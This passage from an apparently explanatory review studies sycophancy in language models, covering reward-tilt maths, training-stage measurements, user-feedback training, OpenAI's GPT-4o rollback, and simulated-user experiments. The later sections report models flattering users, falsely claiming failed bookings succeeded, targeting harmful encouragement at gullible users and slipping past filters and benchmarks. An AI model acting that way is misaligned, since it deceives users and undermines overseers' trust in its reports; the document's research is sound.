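Suppose the policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. The odds of agreement start at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. At s = 1, optimisation multiplies them by e^0.5, or about 1.65, which gives odds of 0.71 and an agreement rate of about 41%. At s = 3 the multiplier is e^1.5, or about 4.5, and the rate is about 66%. (The approximation for small s gives 40.5% in the first case, which is close, and 61.5% in the second.)

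In this example any optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic, because agreement rises from the first step. The quality curves in the previous section had a peak, so a developer could stop before the decline. Here stopping early only limits the increase, to 11 percentage points at s = 1 compared with 36 at s = 3.

KL distance is a poor warning sign here, because the agreement rate can more than double without the policy moving far. The distance is about 0.03 nats at s = 1 and 0.27 at s = 3, much smaller than the distances at which the earlier quality curves peaked. A real training run would use more distance overall because it changes many other things at the same time.

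A difference of 0.5 in reward means that about 62% of raters would choose the agreeing answer. If 55% chose it, the difference would be 0.2, and the policy would agree 34% of the time at s = 1 but about 76% of the time at s = 10. A slight majority among raters can thus lead the policy to agree most of the time, which may be why assistants can be very sycophantic even when the preferences in the data are weak.

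By the same arithmetic, preference training reduces sycophancy when answers that correct the user score higher than answers that agree. If they score 0.5 higher, agreement falls from 30% to about 21% at s = 1 and 9% at s = 3.

Best-of-n behaves similarly, except that it uses only the order of the scores. Shapira and colleagues show that it weights each response by its reward quantile (the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher) raised to the power n − 1. In the example, every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, so best-of-4 returns an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the four samples agrees, which happens 76% of the time. This rate would be the same if the gap in reward were 0.01.

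This algebra applies to any trait that raters favour, including traits unrelated to the user's beliefs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the same result to discuss a separate bias, which comes from shifts in the raters' own state.

### How a few extreme scores can reverse the direction

The reward tilt compares average rewards, but the result of strong optimisation depends on the highest rewards. When s is large, a rare response with a very high reward can outweigh all the others, because the weights grow exponentially with reward.

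Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing response scores 1, while correcting responses usually score 0 but occasionally score much more. The middle column of the table shows this case for the policy that starts at 30% agreement, with 1 in 100 correcting responses scoring 3. The last column swaps the scores of the two groups.

| Optimisation strength s | Agreeing answers always score 0.5 higher | Agreeing answers score higher on average, but a few corrections score very high | Corrections score higher on average, but a few agreeing answers score very high |
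|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 49% | 16% |
| 2 | 54% | 39% | 23% |
| 3 | 66% | 9% | 64% |

In the middle column, agreement rises and then falls sharply, because the policy eventually gives the high-scoring correction, rare at first, most of the time. The last column is more worrying because early measurements could mislead a developer. Sycophancy falls by almost half at s = 1, so the developer might conclude that more training would help, but by s = 3 it is more than double its starting level.

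The last column has a safe early phase, so early stopping would work well there. It also resembles ordinary overoptimisation if the very high scores are mistakes by the reward model. Shapira and colleagues plotted rewards for three randomly chosen prompts and found that the distributions were skewed to different degrees. Real reward models may therefore produce such reversals, but three prompts are too few to show how often.

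### Where does the tilt come from?

Raters compare responses in pairs. When both responses agree with the user, or both correct the user, the choice gives no information about whether agreement as such deserves a higher reward. Only mixed pairs, with one response of each kind, can create a reward tilt. Shapira and colleagues prove that if a Bradley-Terry reward model fits the raters' preferences perfectly, then

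reward tilt = the average, over mixed pairs, of ln[P / (1 − P)],

where P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing response.

Raters can choose agreement more than half the time and still not cause a positive tilt. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1%. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons. The log-odds of winning are 0.41 for the ordinary responses and −4.6 for the bad ones. Their weighted average is about −0.09, so weak optimisation would make this policy slightly less sycophantic. A developer who only counts how often agreement wins can therefore get the direction of the change wrong.

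The reward model in the theorem makes no errors, so the bias towards agreement comes entirely from the raters. Shapira and colleagues therefore propose correcting the reward itself with a penalty on agreement.

### What the theorems assume

The exact results require a reward model that has unlimited data and can assign any score to any response. They also require an optimiser that finds the best policy for each prompt separately. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a habit of agreeing learned on one kind of question may spread to others. The rater analysis also treats every response as either agreeing with the user or correcting them, although real answers often hedge.

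The reward model must also be able to represent the raters' preferences, but sometimes no set of scores can represent them. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses in which the first beats the second 98% of the time, the second beats the third 94%, and the third beats the first 64%. In this example, the average over mixed pairs is positive (0.32), but the best-fitting reward model has a slightly negative tilt (−0.07).

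For imperfect reward models they prove a weaker result. If all the probabilities on mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, then

reward tilt ≥ (average of ln[P / (1 − P)] over mixed pairs) − ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting those probabilities. The guarantee is demanding. If raters choose agreement 60% of the time in every mixed pair, and δ is 0.1, the average error has to be below about 3.6 percentage points before the theorem ensures a positive tilt. Larger errors don't rule out a positive tilt, but in that case one has to measure it.

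### How common is a positive tilt?

Shapira and colleagues measured it in three open reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The prompts came from a benchmark by Sharma and colleagues that adds user pressure to ordinary factual questions. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and suggests that it can. In others, the user challenges the assistant's first answer with "Are you sure?"

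For each prompt, one experiment compared the average reward of 64 responses generated under an instruction to support the user with that of 64 generated under an instruction to be accurate and correct mistakes. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the supportive responses had the higher average. This share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size.

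These reward models favoured correction on most prompts, which fits with crowd-workers usually preferring the truth. The exact share is uncertain, partly because the two instructions may have produced differences in tone or length as well as in agreement, and the experiment did not control for these. Some prompts also contain no real misconception, such as one printed in the paper that asks the assistant for its favourite colour and suggests blue.

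Shapira and colleagues next tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by whether their tilt was positive or negative, and applied best-of-n to a different policy, an open model that had gone through SFT. As n grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the positive-tilt prompts and less sycophantic on the negative-tilt prompts. Some of this effect was inevitable, because they used the same reward model to measure the tilt and to select the answers. But they had measured the tilt on responses that another model was instructed to write, and it still predicted how sycophancy changed in this policy's own responses.

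They also found that a version of the policy trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the SFT version. This is weaker evidence for the mechanism because the comparison covers only two published checkpoints, and other differences in their training could have contributed to the difference in sycophancy.

Because the tilt towards agreement varies by prompt, a single sycophancy rate can mask opposite changes. Optimisation might make an assistant better at correcting users on two-thirds of questions and worse on the rest, while the average improves. This may help explain the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues got when they optimised against Claude 2's reward model.

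### Does it matter who wrote the prompt?

If raters favour agreement partly because they share the user's misconception, the effect should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that these ratings produce more sycophantic reward models and policies than ratings by independent raters.

No published experiment seems to have tested this conjecture directly. The crowd-workers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment judged other people's supposed beliefs, and the experiment had no comparison group of people who held those beliefs. A proper test would give the same pairs of responses to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers, fit a reward model to each group's choices, and compare how much each model rewards agreement with the user.

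The closest evidence comes from a comparison of datasets by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin in favour of validation was largest in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, much smaller in HH-RLHF, where paid workers play the part of a user, and absent in Community Alignment. The conjecture predicts this order. But the datasets also differ in their topics, their instructions to raters and the models that wrote the responses, and across all claims HH-RLHF had a larger margin than Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that Arena voters may just pick the answer they like, while Community Alignment raters are asked for their judgement in a setting that draws more attention to values.

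## At which stage of training does sycophancy appear and grow?

Preference training changes an agreement rate that the policy already has. In the earlier worked example, the policy agreed with a false belief 30% of the time before any optimisation, so a developer who skipped preference training would still have released a model with that rate. A stopping rule can only limit the sycophancy that preference training adds. If most sycophancy comes from pretraining or SFT, stopping early will do little to reduce it.

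Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, because raters sometimes reward agreement and optimisation amplifies small differences in reward. Others have found that models agree with users before they are trained on any preference data. Both sides have good evidence, partly because they measured different behaviours.

### The first measurements

Ethan Perez and colleagues published the test of stated opinions in 2022. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perez's team found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased this agreement nor removed it. The paper also describes two 2023 studies with differing results. Jerry Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in base versions of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters or more, and found that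 it increased with model size and with instruction tuning. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated part of Perez's test on OpenAI's models and found little or no sycophancy in the base models. Only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

Sharma and colleagues studied preference training itself, using three measures of sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy is how much more positive an assistant's comments on a text are when the user claims to like it than when the user claims to dislike it. For example, when they showed Claude 2 a correct argument that the sun looks white from space, it called the argument strong if the user liked it and said it rested on a flawed premise if the user disliked it. Answer sycophancy is the change in accuracy when the user suggests an answer. Mimicry sycophancy is how often the assistant repeats a user's misattribution of a famous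 poem when analysing it, even though it can identify the real poet when asked.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" first applied best-of-n sampling to a version of Claude 1.3, using Claude 2's reward model and up to 32 samples. Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as n grew. The paper then measured sycophancy during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose, even though mimicry had fallen under best-of-n with the same reward model.

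Sharma and colleagues leave explaining this difference to future work, but the experiments differed in ways that could matter. They used different policies, and the reinforcement learning run used its own mix of training prompts. Best-of-32 sampling is also mild optimisation, at about 2.5 nats by the formula given earlier, and weak and strong optimisation can have opposite effects on agreement.

A fall in sycophancy under best-of-n also doesn't mean that the reward model penalised it well. Sharma and colleagues made a comparison reward model by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each dialogue that the Claude 2 reward model scored. The responses it picked were consistently less sycophantic. In another test, they told a policy to be sycophantic and drew 4,096 responses to each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model picked a sycophantic response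 about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that always preferred the truth. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic response even though a truthful one was available.

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues think pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute. They also argue that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out, which did not happen. Claude 2's earlier checkpoints are not public, so outside researchers can't trace where the sycophancy came from.

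### Three open models, checkpoint by checkpoint

Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by using three model families whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of training: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). They ran the tests of pushback, stated opinions and personal advice on every checkpoint. For preference training, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 use DPO, and SmolLM3 uses a related method called APO.

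In all nine comparisons (three model families on three tests), the SFT checkpoint's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the preference-trained checkpoint's. Preference training raised the score in only four cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, and that developers should start addressing sycophancy when they choose pretraining and SFT data.

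The row for OLMo 3 on stated opinions shows why the stages need separate measurements. The scores are percentages.

| Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final model | SFT score as share of DPO score | SFT score as share of final score | Change from SFT to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 | 97.3% | 85.1% | +13.9 points |

DPO added 2.2 points to OLMo 3's opinion score, while the last stage added 11.7. Yang and colleagues describe this last stage as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which automatic checks replace a model of human preferences. They don't explain the jump, and they couldn't examine the responses used in that stage because the developers released only its prompts and rewards. Tülu 3 went through the same kind of stage and its opinion score rose by only 1.5 points, so verifiable rewards don't always have this effect. A developer who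 carefully chose when to stop OLMo 3's preference training would still have missed most of the increase, because it came afterwards.

The 92% figure understates how much preference training mattered for opinions. Chance alone gives about 50% on this test, so only the part of a score above 50% counts as sycophancy. Measured this way, Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint had 83% of the excess agreement found after DPO, and OLMo 3's had 68% of the excess in the final model. The scores are also near their ceiling, which makes further increases look small. DPO raised Tülu 3's score from 84.8% to 92.0%, which nearly halved the share of replies that went against the user, from 15.2% to 8.0%. On philosophical questions, SFT barely changed Tülu 3's score (75.9% to 77.2%), and DPO then raised it to 90.4%.

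In the advice test too, some results changed more than the average. On the Reddit posts whose authors were in the wrong, OLMo 3's base model validated the author in 19.6% of its coherent replies. This rose to 73.9% after SFT and 87.5% after DPO, compared with about 7% for human replies. The base figure is uncertain because only 15% of that model's replies were coherent, but the increase at SFT is too large to dismiss. DPO also made the replies to these posts less direct, but they accepted the author's framing less often, down from 87.7% to 70.3%. The overall advice score rose by only 4 points.

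Results also depend on the training recipe. Three of the four increases under preference training occurred in OLMo 3, whose scores rose on all three tests, and none occurred in SmolLM3. In Tülu 3, preference training increased agreement with opinions but lowered the pushback score. Stopping preference training earlier might therefore have left Tülu 3 less likely to echo opinions but more likely to abandon correct answers.

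### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues also tried to find out which data caused the behaviour. They compared a model's internal activations when it agreed with a user and when it gave the other answer. The average difference over 450 opinion questions defines a direction in the model's activation space. If this direction represents sycophancy, adding it to the activations should make its replies more sycophantic.

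Adding the direction increased sycophancy in two of the three model families. On 20 prompts that sought approval for bad ideas or false beliefs, an AI judge's sycophancy rating rose from 23 to 49.5 out of 100 for SmolLM3, and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3. OLMo 3's rating hardly changed (27.2 to 28).

They then measured how strongly training examples activated the direction. Average activation was similar for SFT and preference data in SmolLM3, higher for SFT data in Tülu 3, and higher for preference data in OLMo 3. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in SFT as in preference training. In each family, the four datasets with the highest averages came from SFT.

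This evidence is weaker than the benchmark scores, and Yang and colleagues say that it does not establish causation. The top-scoring dataset for OLMo 3 consists of school maths problems about invented people. In one, a beef farmer doubts a news report about the weight of cattle and weighs his own herd. The model's answer just works through the calculation, so there is little opportunity for flattery. High-scoring datasets also tended to contain cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", which suggests that the direction partly captures tone.

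DPO trains only on differences between the chosen and rejected responses, so average activation is also a poor guide to what a model learns from it. In all three families, the chosen responses activated the direction more strongly on average. The preference data therefore slightly favoured the direction, even though preference training often failed to raise the benchmark scores.

### How firmly did the model hold its answer?

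Most of these tests count changed answers. Yao and colleagues point out that this count depends both on how much a user's claim influences the model and on how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. They measured the two separately in 13 checkpoints from five lineages, where a lineage is a base model and the models trained from it. The lineages were OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 (which also starts from the Llama 3.1 base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

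They used multiple-choice questions, because the model's probability for each option can be read off directly. Each question appeared once by itself and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". They then calculated

lead = ln P(model's own answer) − ln P(suggested answer)

push = lead before the claim − lead after the claim.

The lead measures firmness, and the push measures influence. The suggested answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the original lead.

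Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.2, so the correct answer has a lead of ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. After the user suggests the wrong answer, the probabilities become 0.35 and 0.45. The lead falls by 1.35 to about −0.25, and the model changes its answer. A more confident model might start at 0.95 and 0.01, a lead of about 4.6. The same drop of 1.35 would leave its correct answer about 25 times as likely as the wrong one. The suggestion influenced both models equally, but a count of changed answers would record sycophancy only in the first.

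Post-training (everything after pretraining) made models much firmer in their answers. It multiplied the chosen answer's typical lead by a factor of two to twenty, depending on the lineage and dataset, while accuracy mostly changed by only a few points. On general-knowledge questions, the released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability of at least 0.89, well above their accuracy. They changed their answers less often than their base models did, even though they were pushed no less.

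If a model changes fewer answers as training continues, it may therefore only be holding to its answers more firmly. A larger lead for its original answer over the alternatives makes the model less likely to accept a bad suggestion when it is right, but also less likely to accept a correction when it is wrong.

### What base models already do

Yao and colleagues varied who made the claim and how forcefully. A professor's statement swayed the models more than that of a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". A user who insisted on an answer swayed them more than either the professor or a user who thought it "might be" right. The researchers compared ten such rankings between each base model and the released model trained from it, across five lineages and four datasets, and found the same order in 196 of 200 cases.

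Deference to a claim in the prompt therefore begins in pretraining, perhaps because treating people's assertions as evidence helps a model predict text, especially when those people seem to know the subject. But the sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, and it still had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. Much of what looks like deference in a base model may just be a tendency to repeat a letter it has recently seen.

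Post-training still strengthened the influence in some models. In base models, a professor's claim or the user's opinion pushed about 1 unit harder than a bare mention, where each unit multiplies the odds of the suggested answer against the model's own by about 2.7. In the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the difference was 2 to 4 units. In the models built on Llama 3.1, including Tülu 3, the influence stayed about as strong as in the base model. Tests on larger versions of Llama and Qwen, up to 72 billion parameters, gave similar results for both push and firmness.

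### Giving up an answer in conversation

The results differed when the user objected after the model had answered. Yao and colleagues sent the message "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which contains no argument or alternative answer. To compare models fairly, they sorted the questions each model had answered correctly into five groups by the size of its lead.

The base models of Llama, Qwen and Mistral mostly kept their answers. When answers were grouped by firmness, these models abandoned no more than 20% in any group, except for Qwen's two least firm groups, and almost none in the firmest. OLMo 2's base model was excluded because it stopped answering with a letter. Released models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned answers more often than its base model at each level of firmness,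 although base models were less steady on one dataset whose questions had only two options.

The comparison shows that this form of sycophancy mostly develops after pretraining. A base model's steadiness isn't necessarily good judgement, though, because the model has had no training in conversation and may simply repeat the answer already in the text.

Sycophancy was already present after SFT in both model lineages with intermediate checkpoints. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint gave up its answers under pushback most often, and DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose through SFT, DPO and the final stage. Yang and colleagues saw the same two patterns with a different pushback test. Tülu 3's sycophancy score fell under DPO, while that of the newer OLMo 3 rose from 60.5% after SFT to 63.8% after DPO and 67.9% in the final model. The agreement between these two quite different tests suggests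 that the training recipe determines whether preference training reduces or increases sycophancy.

Naming an alternative answer had a stronger effect. Post-trained models switched to the wrong answer on 12–52% of questions they had got right when the user said "I think the answer is X" before the model answered, and on 61–100% when the user said it afterwards. Firmness often made little difference. OLMo 2 abandoned all of its firmest answers at every stage from SFT onwards, and the released versions of Llama and Mistral abandoned nearly all of theirs.

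Yao and colleagues call this compliance. A model that treated the user's message as evidence should give up its original answer less often when it had stronger reasons for it. Qwen's released model did behave this way, giving up almost all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest, fewer than its base model did. Post-training can therefore produce a model that considers its own confidence when a user disagrees, although the experiment doesn't show which part of Qwen's training was responsible.

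### Why earlier studies disagreed

Perez's and Wei's tests put the user's opinion in the prompt, where base models already respond to it. Studies that challenge an assistant after it has answered mostly measure a behaviour that post-training adds. Yao and colleagues argue that both kinds of study reported their own measurements correctly but should not have generalised from them.

This distinction also helps explain an apparent conflict between the two studies of open models. Yang and colleagues found high pushback scores in base models, from 59% to 78%, and lower scores after SFT in all three families. But all of their rebuttals named an alternative answer, and half came before the question, as a note stating that this was the answer. Their score therefore combines deference to a claim in the prompt with giving way in conversation. The scores could have fallen after SFT largely because the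 models held to their answers more firmly, though Yang and colleagues didn't measure this.

Yao and colleagues cite other studies from 2026 that fit parts of this account. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found an internal sycophancy direction very early in OLMo 3's pretraining, which carried over to the post-trained model. Marez and colleagues found that instruction tuning mainly makes models firmer, without making them harder to push. Gupta and colleagues inserted misleading cues into prompts for five model families and concluded that base models "barely cave". Their result is compatible with an early internal direction, because a model can have a tendency that is too weak to change many answers.

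Other results are harder to reconcile with these. Genadi and colleagues found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half their answers under a bare challenge, far more than the base models that Yao and colleagues tested. Blank and colleagues found that models become more likely to give way to such challenges mainly during preference training, whereas in Tülu 3 this tendency peaked after SFT. Differences in method may explain some of this, since researchers have used chat templates, free-form answers graded by a judge, and new arguments at each turn. Yao and colleagues read only the first letter of each answer and allowed only one objection, so their results may not apply to models that reason at length or face repeated pressure.

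### Do these models tell us about training on user ratings?

One objection to blaming SFT is that the preference data in these open models may be very different from ratings by people using an assistant. Yang and colleagues list the datasets but don't say who or what chose the preferred responses. Some of the dataset names suggest that AI models produced much of this data. One of OLMo 3's sets is called "llm_judged", and the name of one of SmolLM3's includes two Qwen3 models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion. The objection is therefore plausible, but the names alone don't prove it.

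Even if AI models did choose the responses, the studies wouldn't necessarily understate the effect of preference training. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues described earlier, AI judges chose sycophantic answers more often than human judges did. Whether the studies understate the effect depends on how the labels compare with those of users rating answers to their own questions, and neither study made that comparison.

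Yang and colleagues ran a small check with human preferences, using pairs of replies to Reddit posts. These preferences favoured the sycophancy direction only slightly. The reply that Reddit users preferred scored higher on it in about 52% of pairs, and the average difference was 0.006 to 0.010, depending on the model, compared with 0.020 to 0.025 in the models' own preference data. But people voting on replies to someone else's post are more like independent raters than like users judging replies to themselves.

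A related problem is that much of the SFT data in these recipes came from frontier models that had already gone through preference training. If a new model learns to imitate flattering examples written by such a model, its sycophancy will appear at SFT even though the earlier model's preference training helped cause it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect this influence. Their results show when sycophancy appeared in three models, but don't rule out preference training as an earlier source. Either way, a developer who starts from such data will have sycophancy in the model before their own preference training begins.

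## What happens when users' own ratings are the reward?

The preference data for the open models in the previous section seems to have come largely from AI judges. Companies that run a popular assistant can also train on their users' reactions. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI all let people react to a reply with a thumb or an emoji.

### How a thumbs-up differs from a paid comparison

Paid raters usually compare two responses to the same prompt using written guidelines, whereas users see one response, have no guidelines, and nearly always ignore the feedback button. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Llama model on reactions to Meta's chatbot, where only about 1 message in 1,000 received a heart. The hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and chats where people bonded with the AI, and they often came at the end of a conversation.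 Someone who asks for a tax deadline and gets the right date probably leaves without reacting.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that users' own ratings make reward models more sycophantic, because the user who rates a response also wrote the prompt and usually holds any false belief expressed there.

Users rate answers immediately, so someone who asks whether to quit their job and hears that it would be a brave decision can press thumbs-up months before finding out whether the advice was good. Often users can't check the answer at all. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant tries to book a flight, the booking system returns an error, and the user sees only what the assistant writes about it.

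Williams and colleagues also point out that a policy normally has no information about the paid annotator who will judge it, so training can only reinforce tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's messages reveal a good deal about the user, so training on users' ratings can produce different behaviour for different people. The same can happen with paid raters who hold the conversation themselves, as they did for HH-RLHF.

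### From hearts to a reward

Han and colleagues trained a classifier rather than a Bradley-Terry reward model, which learns from pairs of responses, because users give hearts to individual responses. The classifier estimates the probability p that a response will receive a heart, given the prompt and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. For each training example, the loss is −ln p if the user gave a heart and −ln(1 − p) if not. They used a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, since at the natural share a classifier could do well by always predicting no heart. A response without a heart counts as a negative example even if the user was happy with it.

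Given one response with a heart and one without, the classifier scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. But the two responses usually come from different conversations, so its scores may partly reflect cheerful topics or grateful users. Those differences don't help it choose between two responses to the same prompt.

Han and colleagues took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one response at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the rater had chosen it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single responses was only about 3% less accurate at ranking new pairs than one trained on full pairs. This test is easier than learning from users' own ratings, because each label still came from someone who had compared two responses to the same prompt.

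Developers can also train on single ratings without a reward model. Williams and colleagues did this with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which makes responses with a thumbs-up more likely and responses with a thumbs-down less likely. It works roughly like DPO, but with single ratings instead of pairs.

### A live test on Meta's chatbot

Han and colleagues first checked whether hearts were related to continued use. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies that new users gave a heart on their first day, their odds of still using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher. The figure for thumbs-up was 5%. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the classifier's average score on a fixed set of prompts also correlated strongly (0.95) with the change in hearts when users tried each version.

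The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three used the same reward models for helpfulness and safety, built from paid annotators' judgements, and differed only in the weight given to hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
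| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The moderate version's gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time if the score dropped by 0.25 on every prompt.

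Training on hearts made the responses more cheerful without making them longer. It also made the model say goodbye too often. When one user typed gibberish several times, the aggressive version said goodbye after each message. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people tend to give hearts when a pleasant conversation ends. This is an example of causal Goodhart, since saying goodbye doesn't make a conversation pleasant. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

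A developer who judged the three versions by hearts would have released the aggressive one, which had the most obvious fault.

Han and colleagues did not measure whether the model agreed with false beliefs more often, so the experiment is not direct evidence about sycophancy, but some of their findings are worrying. The classifier was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised valid refusals, because users rarely react well to a refusal. Filtering the training data for such cases barely helped. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a user may particularly want agreement.

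### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of sycophancy linked to user ratings. Most of what outsiders know about its causes comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. The company trains ChatGPT's models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, and the weights on those signals affect how the models behave. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and fresher data.

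The new model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour. In A/B tests, the small share of users who got the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI also has experts chat with each model before launch. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, but some were concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off.

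OpenAI therefore had to choose between good metrics and a few people's impressions. It launched because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday something had clearly gone wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation) late on Sunday. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

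OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the sycophancy. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable responses, so it probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first statement on 29 April, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had given a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

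Reward tilts show how harmless-looking changes could combine in this way. When a developer adds up several weighted rewards, the total tilt is the weighted sum of their tilts. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the primary reward has a weight of 1 and a tilt of −0.3, so it favours correcting the user. Adding a thumbs reward with a tilt of 0.9 and a weight of 0.2 brings the total to −0.12, while halving the primary reward's weight instead brings it to −0.15. The total still favours correction after either change alone, but making both changes brings it to +0.03, and optimisation starts to increase agreement.

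OpenAI has not published the actual reward weights, and its account describes no experiment that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The account is clearer about why the A/B tests missed the problem. These tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, all of which reflect what users like in the short term. If users' preference for agreement helped make the model sycophantic, it would also have improved the model's test results.

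OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These commitments change how OpenAI reviews models but don't include removing thumbs data from training. In comments collected in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, the former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe welcomed the account but called any use of thumbs-up data in training "risky", because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

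### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues had studied the same incentive a few months earlier, using user ratings as the main training signal. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model that behaved well in nearly all of their test conversations. In each round, the policy talked to users simulated by another language model, which also rated the policy's replies. They then used KTO to train the policy on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

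The team built four settings in which a user might reward harmful behaviour. In therapy-like chats, the simulated users wanted support for things like drug use or violence. In political chats, they wanted agreement. In the third setting, they asked for advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and in the fourth, they asked for help with a booking that was bound to fail.

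Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds in every setting and became more extreme with further training. Users tended to rate the policy badly when it reported a booking error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Most real users would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which only 2% of users gave good ratings for harmful encouragement. The policy learned to give those users harmful encouragement and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice. Those users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible, but a similar pattern appeared without such hints.

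The formula for the optimal policy applies to each prompt separately, which helps explain why such a small group was enough. If a user's messages reveal how they will rate responses, the other 98% of users have no effect on the best response to that user. A real network shares parameters across prompts, which could have kept it from treating the two groups differently, but did not in this experiment.

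Ordinary tests mostly failed to detect the change. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on the sycophancy benchmarks of Sharma and colleagues, and when only 2% of users were gullible, there was no difference in scores.

The team tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it did improve benchmark scores, so a developer relying on those scores would have underestimated the problem. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the policy switched from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to steering users away from booking, a form of deception the filter was worse at catching.

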